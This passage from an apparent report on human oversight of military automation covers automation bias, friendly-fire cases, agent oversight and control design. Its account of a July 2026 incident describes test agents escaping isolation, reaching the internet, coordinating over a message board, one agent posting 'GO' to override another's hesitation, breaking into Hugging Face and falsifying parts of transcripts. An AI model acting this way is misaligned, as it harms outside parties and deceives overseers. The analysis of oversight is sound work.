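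The Israeli military denied the central claim. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions. Both accounts could be partly true, since a tired officer with a long list could skip an examination that the rules require. Outsiders can't establish how many officers worked in this way, for how long, whether others had studied the same names beforehand, or how many of the people killed were wrongly marked. They also can't verify the 10% figure, which comes from the same anonymous sources and depends on what the checkers counted as an error.

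If the officer's description is accurate, this was approval without inspection. A person authorised each strike, others planned it and a crew dropped the bomb, so by the American definition no autonomous weapon was involved. But checking that a target is male catches an error only when Lavender has marked a woman. A man with the same name as a militant, or one who had been given a militant's old phone, would pass. In the earlier example of a thousand proposals, this kind of approval would leave nearly all the wrong targets in place, just as an unused veto would.

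The army also created the time pressure itself, since the officer was not responding to an incoming missile. ARI proposes a minimum of five seconds, so every one of these 20-second approvals would have met it.

### What the combat record leaves out

When an operator correctly vetoes an engagement, there is usually no wreckage and no inquiry, so accident reports alone cannot show what share of a system's errors operators catch. Suppose one crew receives 20 wrong proposals to fire and stops 10, while another receives 1,000 and stops 990. The first crew catches half of the errors and the second 99%, but the public sees ten shoot-downs from each.

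A few good judgments are known because they happened alongside a disaster. We know that the captain of the Sides judged flight 655 correctly only because the crew of the Vincennes misjudged it. The third jet that the Gettysburg tracked may be another example, or the cruiser's crew may never have reached the point of firing at it.

It's equally hard to say how often operators had the chance to go wrong. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the 2003 war and estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two shoot-downs in millions of observations suggests that the system was very safe. But the board also counted only nine engagements of ballistic missiles, so about two in every eleven targets Patriot attacked were friendly, which suggests that it was dangerous. Both figures are fair, but the first is a share of possible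 observations and the second is a share of targets attacked. There is even less data for the Gettysburg. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times, but the relevant number is how many friendly aircraft flew past ships with nervous crews.

Besides firing on friendly forces, operators can make the mistake of holding fire against a real attacker. In May 1987 the frigate Stark held its fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and two missiles from the jet killed 37 sailors. A collection of wrongful shoot-downs makes holding fire look safe. Rogers had good reason to know that it wasn't, and Fogarty names the thought of the Stark among the pressures on him.

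Even a well-documented case depends on what the machine recorded. The Vincennes first reported that it had destroyed an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. Crowe also told the public that the airliner had been diving, flying faster than 500 miles an hour and outside its usual corridor. Fogarty's report contradicted him on all three points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the tapes, the sincere recollections of several trained witnesses would probably have become the official history. Armed forces also investigate themselves and choose what to release. The Navy at first withheld the fact that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters, according to Cox, and it redacted much of the Gettysburg report.

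The same tapes could help fill the gap in records of vetoes. Investigators in 1988 used them to reconstruct which tracks each console operator had called up, and for how long. If an armed force kept such data from uneventful watches, it could count how often crews stopped wrong engagements and how often they stopped correct ones, without waiting for another fatal incident.

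## What experiments show about monitoring and intervention

Experiments can show how often operators catch a machine's mistakes, which accident reports can't. Researchers plant a known number of errors and count how many the operators catch. These experiments lose some realism, because nobody dies from a mistake in a simulator and the participants are often students.

### Four ways to miss an error

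Suppose a Phalanx gun in automatic mode treats a returning helicopter as a threat. The sailor at the panel could stop the gun but doesn't, which could have four quite different explanations.

After two hours of empty sky, the sailor may not notice the new track. This is a lapse of *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Or the sailor may see the track but not check it, because the program has been right every time before, which researchers call *complacency*. Or the sailor may check, decide that the object is probably a helicopter, and defer to the program anyway. Finally, the sailor may run out of time to work out what the object is, having lost *situation awareness*, a grasp of what is nearby, what it is doing and where it will be next.

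Automation bias covers both the unchecked track and the abandoned judgment. Most of the experiments below measure only the second, because it is easy to record a person changing an answer. A record of the sailor's console could help to tell all four apart:

| Failure | What the record would show | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | The sailor never opens the track | An alarm, or a shorter watch |
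| Not checking | The sailor opens the track but no other data | A check that nobody can skip |
| Deferring | The sailor looks at contrary evidence and still lets the gun fire | Knowing when the program tends to be wrong |
| Not understanding in time | The sailor calls up a lot of data and acts too late | A clearer display, or earlier involvement |

An alarm may help a sailor who has stopped watching, but it does little for one who has seen the evidence and trusts the program more than the evidence.

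### Watching a weapon that fires by itself

In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) asked 12 pilots to do three jobs at once in a flight simulator. They followed a flight path, watched five lights and four gauges for abnormal readings, and attacked cubes, spheres and pyramids on the ground, each of which needed a different weapon. With full automation, the computer found, identified and fired at each target. With partial automation, it did everything except fire, and the pilot made that decision. The pilots always flew and watched the lights and gauges themselves.

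In Hancock's experiment, the pilots responded to abnormal readings significantly faster when they kept the decision to fire, although he had expected full automation to leave them more attention for their other jobs. A likely reason is that automation removed only the small action of firing. The pilots still had to do all the monitoring, because Hancock had told them that they would have to report how many targets the computer destroyed correctly. He cites 1996 work by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, which showed that a fully automated task becomes an extra monitoring task. He concludes that pilots should keep control over the release of weapons.

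The experiment supports approval mode because it seems to leave the operator more attention for everything else, not because of its accuracy. But the pilots saw only about one target a minute. If a target had appeared every six seconds, deciding whether to fire might have taken all of their attention.

The result is also only indirect evidence about vigilance. Each automated trial lasted six minutes, while a sailor may watch a quiet screen for hours. The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target in each of those trials, but Hancock included that error to make sure the pilots kept watching. The main comparison is of how fast the pilots responded to lights and gauges, and a pilot could respond quickly to those and still fail to notice the wrong weapon.

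### Giving way to wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested deference with far more people. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a picture of an aircraft and judge from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI program or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

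The comparison of errors covers the easier pictures, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). They also give lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

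Even the higher figures probably understate how often people yielded to wrong advice. Such advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right, and many first answers were wrong. In practice rounds with no time limit, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to chance. Judging by the number of trials, the analysis seems to include cases in which the AI agreed with a wrong first answer. If people did as well in the real rounds as in practice, the cadets gave up a correct answer about 11% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the public about 35%.

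The practice scores also suggest that some of what the study counts as automation bias among the public may be reasonable self-doubt, since someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own guess to a program's. The gap between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores. But a soldier who can't identify an aircraft needs different help from one who can but defers to a program, and this experiment doesn't fully separate the two.

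The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a program's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues count this in 44.4% of the cadets' trials with AI advice and 45.1% of the public's. Like the earlier figures, these need care because they seem to include people who were right from the start, received matching AI advice, and kept their answer.

The researchers cite the Vincennes as a real case of algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The Navy's inquiry did not go that far, but the case is still a good example of a crew that disbelieved accurate data, and it shows that teaching operators to distrust machines in general could be dangerous.

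The public sample came from a larger experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to about 9,000 adults and asked how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about a technology, and that more knowledge corrects this.

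The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate isn't necessarily worse. The upper end is also based on only 25 participants, those who answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

### Why a reliable program can have a worse supervisor

An operator may become less likely to catch a program's errors as the program improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

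One cause is arithmetic. Suppose an operator examines 10,000 proposals, objects to 90% of the wrong ones, and mistakenly objects to 2% of the right ones. These rates are invented, and they stay the same while the program gets better:

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Wrong proposals stopped | Right proposals stopped | Share of objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
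| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 200 | 4% |

The operator is equally skilled in every row, but with the most reliable program, about 22 of every 23 objections are mistakes. An operator who learns how each case turned out will find that disagreeing with the program is nearly always wrong. It then seems sensible to stop disagreeing, and the few errors the operator was there to catch go through.

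Operators also get less practice at catching errors as a system becomes more reliable. An operator who sees 50 proposals a shift will meet a wrong one every two shifts on average if 1% are wrong, but only every 20 shifts if 0.1% are wrong. Months may pass between errors, and the next one may be very different from the last.

A more accurate program can still be the better choice even if it leads the operator to check less. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 proposals are wrong and the operator catches 90% of those errors, so 10 get through. If engineers cut the error rate to 0.1% and the operator stops checking altogether, 10 errors still get through. If the operator keeps checking enough to catch even one of them, the system is safer than before.

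The danger comes from counting the same protection twice. If the software makes ten errors in 10,000 proposals, an official who assumes that the operator still catches 90% of them will expect one wrong attack, but there will be ten if the operator has stopped checking. That operator will also be unprepared when a software fault suddenly makes a hundred proposals in a row wrong.

Experiments show a similar trade-off when a program does more of the work. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss, ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did and correlated that rank with how well people performed. The correlation was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to take over. Situation awareness tended to fall as automation increased (a correlation of −0.29). Workload tended to fall too, but that result narrowly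 missed statistical significance.

Harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. On Phalanx, that is roughly the change from displaying a track's speed and course to displaying "recommend fire". In approval mode, the system already chooses the action, even though a person still fires the gun.

People who have only been watching may also need time to catch up when the machine fails, as drivers do when they take back control of a car. In one experiment, an expert system helped people with a navigation task and then broke down. After the failure, people took longer to make decisions, and the delays were associated with low situation awareness. Those who had kept more control over the task lost less situation awareness. An operator who has been classifying tracks will probably recognise an unusual one sooner than one who has been approving the program's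 classifications.

### When experienced operators step in

An operator who notices a problem still has to decide when to act. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied that decision with 27 people who supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had moderate experience of AI or robotics, and five had substantial experience. Everyone watched the same four recordings, in which the robot eventually got stuck or ignored an unexplored tunnel. They could intervene once per recording by marking a place on the map for the robot to drive to. The recording then stopped, and the researchers simulated what the robot would have done next.

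Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants. They reacted to plain cues, such as a robot that had stopped moving or was close to a wall. The others waited until closer to failure because they thought the robot might free itself. One intermediate participant gave it 10 to 20 seconds to do so.

The robot also explored significantly more ground after the later interventions than after novices' interventions or with no help. Novices' help made no significant difference. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with human help.

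Waiting may not be what helped. Experienced people also gave better directions, pointing the robot away from trouble, while novices sometimes sent it into a narrow tunnel. The rules also favored waiting. A novice who used the one allowed intervention before the robot reached its main obstacle had none left when it got there, whereas a real supervisor could step in again. And a stuck robot stays where it is, so waiting only loses time.

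A drone diving on a target doesn't give its operator that freedom. Suppose a drone is steering towards the wrong lorry, and 60% of such errors correct themselves within two seconds. Let a needless abort cost 1 and a wrong attack cost 50. By waiting two seconds, the operator avoids a needless abort 60% of the time, which saves 0.6 on average. In the other 40% of cases the operator has to abort after all, and there is some chance, *q*, that the command now arrives too late. The expected cost of that is

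0.4 × *q* × 50 = 20*q*

Waiting is therefore better only if *q* is below 3%. The experienced operator is right to wait with a minute left before impact, when *q* may be close to zero, but not with three seconds left. An operator who learned to wait while supervising machines that left more time to correct errors may have to unlearn the habit before supervising a weapon.

The finding about timing is also uncertain. Expertise accounted for about 10% of the variation that the choice of tunnel and its interaction with expertise left unexplained. But the analysis appears to treat each person's four attempts as independent, although someone who is patient in one tunnel will probably be patient in the next. If so, it overstates how much evidence the 27 participants provide. Only five of them were experienced.

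Participants' confidence poorly predicted their skill, so a commander who chose supervisors by confidence would often pick the least capable volunteers. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, the experienced group 6.8, and the intermediate group 4.2.

### Remedies and what they cost

Kahn and colleagues think there has been too little testing of automation bias in military decision aids and of ways to reduce it. The available experiments give some clues about what might work.

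Training may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. But the cadets differed in other ways. The academy had selected them, 59% had a scientific or technical education compared with 36% of the public, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public, when AI tools had become more familiar. Researchers could isolate the effect of training by giving a course to a random half of a class before the test and to the other half afterwards. They would also need to test courses of different lengths, because if Horowitz and Kahn's curve reflects the effect of learning, an hour's introduction to AI could make soldiers rely on it more, while a longer course could make them rely on it less.

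A console could also tell operators how far to trust each recommendation. In a simple version of this, the researchers in the aircraft experiment described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still undergoing testing. Cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from the advisers described as tested and 4.6% of those from the others, while the public's rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. But the advisers described as tested weren't right more often, because the researchers randomised accuracy separately. The cadets were therefore responding to the label, which helps only when the label is accurate and otherwise does harm.

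Labels of this kind are hard to keep accurate in war. ARI warns that a model can be confidently wrong about conditions that its training data didn't include. A display could therefore read "94% confident" in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The image-recognition software in Maven, an American targeting system, was trained mainly on pictures of the Middle East. When the United States first tried it over Ukraine, it was of little use until engineers added satellite pictures of Ukrainian terrain.

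Explaining an AI system's recommendations doesn't reliably keep people from trusting them when they shouldn't. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The review found that the most effective designs get people to question the output and verify it independently.

A console can require an independent judgment by hiding the program's recommendation until operators have entered their own answer. The aircraft experiments used this procedure, and participants still gave way to wrong advice after committing themselves to an answer. Deference might be more common on a console that displays "recommend fire" from the start, and it would certainly be harder to detect, because the operator may never form a separate opinion. The experiments can't show how much answering first helps,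 because no participant saw the advice first.

The main drawback of a forced check is delay, which a crew can usually accept when the target is a parked lorry but not when it is an incoming missile. The check also depends on operators understanding what it does. According to ARI, the US Army began keeping Patriot launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado so that firing would require a deliberate human step. The order to bring them to "ready" before the second shoot-down accidentally removed that safeguard.

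*Planted errors* could again give operators practice at catching errors and a reason to look for them. In the last row of the table above, the program makes 10 errors in 10,000 proposals. If the console adds 200 false proposals as tests and the operator still catches 90% of all errors, the operator will make about 189 correct objections and about 200 mistaken ones. The share of objections that are correct rises from 4% to almost half, so it becomes worthwhile again for the operator to disagree with the program.

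The tests take up only 2% more of the operator's time, but a crew may start to treat anything odd as a test, because only one wrong proposal in 21 is a real error. The console must also prevent a real weapon from firing when the operator approves a test proposal. This is easy in a training session but much harder on a loaded gun in automatic mode, where a simulated missile could trigger the accident that the test was meant to prevent.

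Operators can stay in practice by alternating between manual and automatic control. Hancock describes experiments with this approach and warns of the problems caused by each handover, when a person takes up, gives up or resumes a task. Changing operators causes similar problems, as the Gettysburg's change of watch showed. A fresh operator may watch the screen more closely than a tired one but know less about what is on it.

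Most participants in the tunnel experiment, especially the novices, wanted the robot to ask for help so that they wouldn't have to spot its problems themselves. But people may then do nothing when the robot raises no alarm, an error of omission that Kahn and colleagues distinguish from following bad advice. The robot can ask only about problems it detects, and a program that has confidently mistaken a bus for a rocket launcher would not ask for help.

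*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) suggests making interventions temporary, so that the system returns to normal by itself after a set time or event. A sailor might block the Phalanx gun from firing into one sector for five minutes while a helicopter lands. Nobody would then have to remember to switch the gun back, which would remove one source of confusion about its mode. But if the helicopter is late and the five minutes run out before it lands, the gun becomes dangerous to it again without anyone having decided to lift the block. For a weapon, it would be safer to end the block when the helicopter has landed, or to have the console warn the sailor shortly before time runs out.

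Herrmann also points out that operators can use interventions to learn. In one example, a plant's AI predicts that a pump will fail, and an operator with a spare ready lets it run to see whether the prediction was right. A weapon crew cannot let a doubtful attack go ahead to test the system's judgment, but after vetoing one, it can often keep tracking the object and find out what it was. Without such feedback, an operator may supervise a weapon for years and never learn which vetoes were correct.

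### From students to combat crews

These experiments are better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it will. Even in a quiet room with nothing at stake, some people abandoned a correct answer because a program disagreed. Fear and urgency probably wouldn't eliminate that tendency, but the 8.3% figure is not a suitable estimate for a weapon's safety calculation.

The rate in combat could be higher. About half of the advice in the aircraft experiment was wrong, and an armed force wouldn't field a weapon that was wrong that often, so real operators have much better reason to defer. The cadets also finished in a median of 12 minutes, which left little time for boredom to build up.

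But the rate could also be lower. A trained radar operator knows the job far better than a cadet knows wing shapes after five practice pictures, and has much more reason to be careful. Hancock's pilots were closer to professional crews in that they could already fly, with about 100 to 5,500 hours of experience, but they came from civil aviation and the targets they shot at were cubes.

Jamieson and Skraaning raise a deeper objection, arguing that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind rather than degree and are essentially unpredictable. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from it. The shoot-downs described earlier partly support their argument. Each involved several people, often on more than one ship or aircraft, and errors grew as one person passed them to another. The aircraft and tunnel experiments tested people one at a time, so they can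 help explain why one console operator accepted a wrong label, but not why a whole control room did.

Their objection is weaker against the narrowest findings. If pilots respond more slowly to a warning light while watching a weapon fire automatically, a designer has good reason to test for the same effect on a real console, even though the experiment can't show how large it would be there.

Combat also differs from the laboratory in the instructions people receive. Participants in the aircraft experiment were free to reject the advice and had no orders to trust it. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could tell soldiers to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, and that senior officers would then be at fault, not a biased operator. They think early reports that Lavender's users had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the confidence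 levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had also learned in training to trust the system. Testing operators for automation bias would not reveal problems with such instructions or training, because an operator who follows them is doing what the organisation asked.

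## Software agents in command systems and cyber operations

In most of those experiments, people judged one picture or proposal at a time. A software agent may take a hundred steps to finish a job, and its operator may never get a chance to judge them all together.

Suppose an agent has to free space on a server and repair a faulty database. It deletes the old backups, which seems safe because the live database still holds the data. Later it wipes the live database to rebuild it, which seems safe because there are backups. An operator who reviewed each step separately could reasonably approve both, and the data would be lost.

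### Why checking each step isn't enough

Phalanx can do little except aim, fire and stop firing, so its crew knows in advance what a mistake would look like. A software agent's possible actions depend on how it combines its tools, permissions and data, and nobody can list all the combinations beforehand. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) collected 240 testing practices from mostly American, British and NATO documents and asked what each one assumes about the system under test. They argue that agents weaken all the main assumptions, including that a tester can sort behaviour into types and try an example of each. They base this argument on reasoning about how agents work and ran no tests of their own.

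In one scenario, an agent that moves military units around a theatre of operations proposes two transfers. The first sends a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The second removes the unit that screens the main attacking force, an hour before the attack. A rule that lets the agent reassign units without approval would allow both, and a tester who tried one example might see only the harmless transfer. A commander could write a special rule for screening units, but would then have to anticipate every other transfer that is usually harmless and occasionally disastrous.

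Long chains of steps also create more chances for error. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a 50-step job without error only about 61% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, because each step builds on the last. An early mistake can spread, although the agent may also find and fix it.

At 8 seconds a step, an operator could check all 50 steps in just under seven minutes. But checking each step would not have saved the database, because the danger lay in the combination of steps. People also don't seem to check every step. Richard and colleagues cite early studies of software and web agents in which people relied on rules of thumb and checked selectively because they couldn't inspect everything as it happened.

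### Three sound plans that fail together

In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, a coordinating agent plans a campaign by assigning supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three separate subagents. Each subagent returns a valid plan, but the plans may assume different positions and times. The scenario contains no figures, so the figures below are invented.

A brigade has to cross a river from west to east. The supply subagent plans for a 06:00 crossing and sends fuel lorries to the east bank for 08:00. The strike subagent plans for a noon crossing, so it treats the east bank as empty of friendly troops until then and schedules an attack on enemy guns there for 09:00. The collection subagent also plans for a noon crossing and sends a drone to observe the east bank at 10:00. If the brigade crosses at 06:00, the strike lands among friendly troops and lorries, and the drone that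 might have detected them arrives an hour later.

Three officers could each review one plan competently, approve it, and still miss a conflict between the plans, because no single plan contains an error. Human staffs make this kind of mistake too, but a supply officer and a strike officer have to talk to each other, and the conflict may come up when they do. Richard and colleagues point out that when a coordinating agent takes over those exchanges, the checking that went with them disappears.

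An operator would have a better chance of catching the clash between 06:00 and noon with one combined plan and a list of what each part assumes. A simple program could also catch it if every subagent had to enter the crossing time in a fixed field, but in the scenario subagents may pass along their results in ordinary prose, which is much harder to compare automatically.

As with a drone swarm, an agent's proposals may also arrive faster than an officer can judge them. Richard and colleagues want armed forces to record when operators reject a proposal and why. A low rejection rate could mean that officers have stopped checking or that the agent is nearly always right, so the record would be more informative if some proposals contained planted errors.

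Agents that keep a memory create a further difficulty when the watch changes. In a scenario about a naval task group, the relieving officer inherits an up-to-date picture from the agent but can't tell which parts came from sensors and which the agent inferred. The officer might therefore treat a guess as a fact, whereas the Gettysburg's new watch lacked a fact that the old one knew.

### The Pentagon's Agent Network

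The Pentagon is already building software agents into its command systems. On 25 June 2026 it announced Agent Network, a set of agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". Like the Pentagon official quoted earlier, the department says the software "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The official also told Bloomberg, in the report NDTV carried, that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions".

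If those statements are accurate, a person approves any strike that comes out of the network, but it is unclear from them how much information that person has. The software produces options "within seconds", and a commander may need far longer to judge them. The commander also chooses only from the options the agents present. If agents find 400 possible targets and show three, a person makes the final selection, but the software has set aside 397 others that perhaps nobody will look at. Richard and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that chooses which information sources to consult gains a share of the decision.

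The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the project, describes the network's range as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be in military decision-making and predictive targeting, with people in supervisory roles. The public descriptions don't specify which steps wait for human approval. People may approve every strike, for instance if the agents only pass on a commander's orders, or "supervisory" could mean that someone watches and steps in when something looks wrong.

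The agents may be harder to track than the announcement suggests. *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Defense One, 2026) cites an intelligence security official from outside the programme who said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. The article adds that governing all of the agents will be nearly impossible. The same official was enthusiastic about letting people across the department build their own agents.

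Cyber Protection Teams defend military networks. A task force at Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a team made up entirely of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), though this doesn't necessarily mean the team is in service.

The 2023 weapons directive excludes cyberspace, so an agent that selected and disabled a power company's computers without human approval wouldn't need the senior approvals that an autonomous drone needs. The law of war and other military rules would still apply. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous cyber weapon in nearly the directive's terms, as a state-authorised system that chooses its targets and actions without real-time approval of each engagement. The paper notes that Additional Protocol I requires states to review new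 weapons for legality, and that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

### A break-in that took nine days to trace

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, and nobody told them to attack another company.

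The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a test run, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
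| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the intrusion to its agents and begins to contain them |

OpenAI's alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and the company made the connection nine days after the attack began. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion by then. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

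The volume of activity made ordinary supervision impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. One person spending 8 seconds on each item would need six and a half days without sleep to look at everything, longer than the agents took to produce it.

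Yet speed doesn't explain the earlier failures. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, staff could have stopped the run, but they investigated and let it continue. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people leading the response on 5 July didn't grasp the importance of the message board, which another team had seen in May. In 1988 the captain of the Sides also had a correct assessment that never reached the people who needed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

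But a stop in June might not have been enough, because stopping a run helps only if people understand what went wrong before they restart it. OpenAI cut the agents off on 5 July, and about a day after the tests resumed, the agents found another way onto the internet.

OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its products on records of the incident, and reports that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. That is plausible, but the company was testing its own system and already knew what to look for. A flag is also useful only if it leads to action, and the June alert led to none. For an action that no test should ever need, such as entering another company's servers, an automatic block would be more dependable than a warning to somebody on call.

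The records were not fully reliable. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. This matters for any plan to have a second AI program review an agent's account of its work. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting an agent's reasoning, while leaving its actions unchanged, raised an AI reviewer's rate of false positives by up to 90%. Equipment that the agent can't alter would provide a better record, much as the Vincennes's data tapes were independent of its crew's memories.

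An approval step can exist without a person in it. In one exchange, an agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting in its written reasoning that the user had not asked for an attack on an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board, with a six-minute deadline. A system that waits for approval therefore has to verify that the approval came from an authorised human.

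This is a single incident involving research models and reduced safeguards, so it can't show how long detection usually takes. The dates for OpenAI's response come only from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover that part. Even so, this was a leading AI company testing agents on its own equipment, with security staff on call. A military unit running agents across several networks during a war would probably find detection harder.

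### Putting approval where undoing ends

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and both companies could replace stolen passwords. But nobody could undo the copying of Hugging Face's private code.

This difference can change which default is better. In the earlier example, where 2% of proposals were wrong, approval and veto were equally good when a wrong action did 49 times as much harm as a missed right one. If a wrong action does 200 times as much harm, approval is clearly better. But if staff can easily undo nine in ten wrong actions before they do harm, the average falls to 20 times, and it becomes better to let the agent act and correct it afterwards.

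An undo button helps only if somebody notices the harm in time. If the harm is complete after six hours and the alert comes after six days, the button is useless and the cost is back at 200. Nayak and colleagues include this timing in a score for human control. They rate the time between when the people who deployed the system can see an action and when it becomes irreversible, from 0 if there is no gap to 1 if the gap is hours or more. The score also covers how well those people can understand, predict, override and audit the system.

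The total score can be misleading because time counts for only 10% of it. A system that gave the operator no time to intervene but scored perfectly elsewhere would get 0.90. That is above the threshold of 0.875 that Nayak and colleagues set for a target that is 85% likely to be civilian, even though the operator could never use the override. They describe the weights as illustrative and require a separate check of each component, which this system would fail. The separate check is more useful than the total, because a good override doesn't help an operator who has no time to use it.

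For an agent in a headquarters or on a network, the possible actions differ widely:

| Action | Can people undo it? | Sensible control |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a plan | Yes, until somebody acts on it | Review the finished plan |
| Change a setting | Usually, if the system keeps the old one | Let the agent act, and alert an operator |
| Disconnect a computer | Yes, but not the work lost meanwhile | Automatic for a laptop, approval for a hospital server |
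| Reassign a unit | Until it has gone too far to return in time | Approval when an attack is near |
| Delete data | Only with a working backup | A delay or approval |
| Send data outside | No | Approval or a block |
| Strike a target | No | Approval, unless waiting is worse, as with an incoming missile |

Whether an action can be reversed can change with the circumstances. A commander can call back the screening unit within a few minutes of its departure, but perhaps not half an hour later. Approval should come just before the last point when people can still reverse the result, and it should cover everything the agent has done up to then. An operator asked to approve "wipe the database" should also see that the agent deleted the backups that morning.

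Designers can sometimes delay the point at which an action becomes irreversible. A server that keeps deleted files for 30 days makes deletion reversible for that time without requiring human approval. An order that takes effect after ten minutes gives a headquarters time to cancel it, but nobody can reverse a missile strike after impact. Defense One quotes the founder of a software firm about a company whose agent wiped a production database. A delay before the deletion became permanent might have made that error harmless.

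Software can also enforce some of these limits without an operator. Richard and colleagues describe a separate program that checks an agent's output against a set of rules just before it becomes a command, and blocks it if it breaks one. This resembles the monitor that keeps an aircraft above its minimum altitude. It suits narrow rules, such as "delete nothing without a tested backup", but is much less useful for a goal such as "support the main attack", which is too vague for a program to check.

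People still need a way to intervene part-way through a job. Herrmann distinguishes pausing or taking over a running process from rejecting or changing one decision. An operator needs both options, because an agent can propose another transfer after one is rejected, and pausing everything may leave a job half done. If the operator in the river example pauses the agents after the lorries have left but before the brigade has its orders, the fuel will arrive on the east bank with nobody there to protect it. Designers therefore have to build safe stopping points into the chain of actions and show the operator how far away the next one is.

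## Does supervision at machine speed amount to human control?

A sailor supervising Phalanx in automatic mode may have a working stop button and seven seconds to use it. Governments, campaigners and military researchers mostly agree about what that sailor can do, but they disagree about whether it amounts to human control and whether an attack needs human control at the moment it happens.

### What each standard asks of an operator

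The American standard is the most flexible. The Department of Defense requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security notes that nobody has formally defined the phrase, and that in 2016 the US mission to the UN called it deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's surroundings. An operator might therefore have to approve each shot, or only watch. If the people who planned and launched the attack exercised enough judgment beforehand, the operator might have nothing to do.

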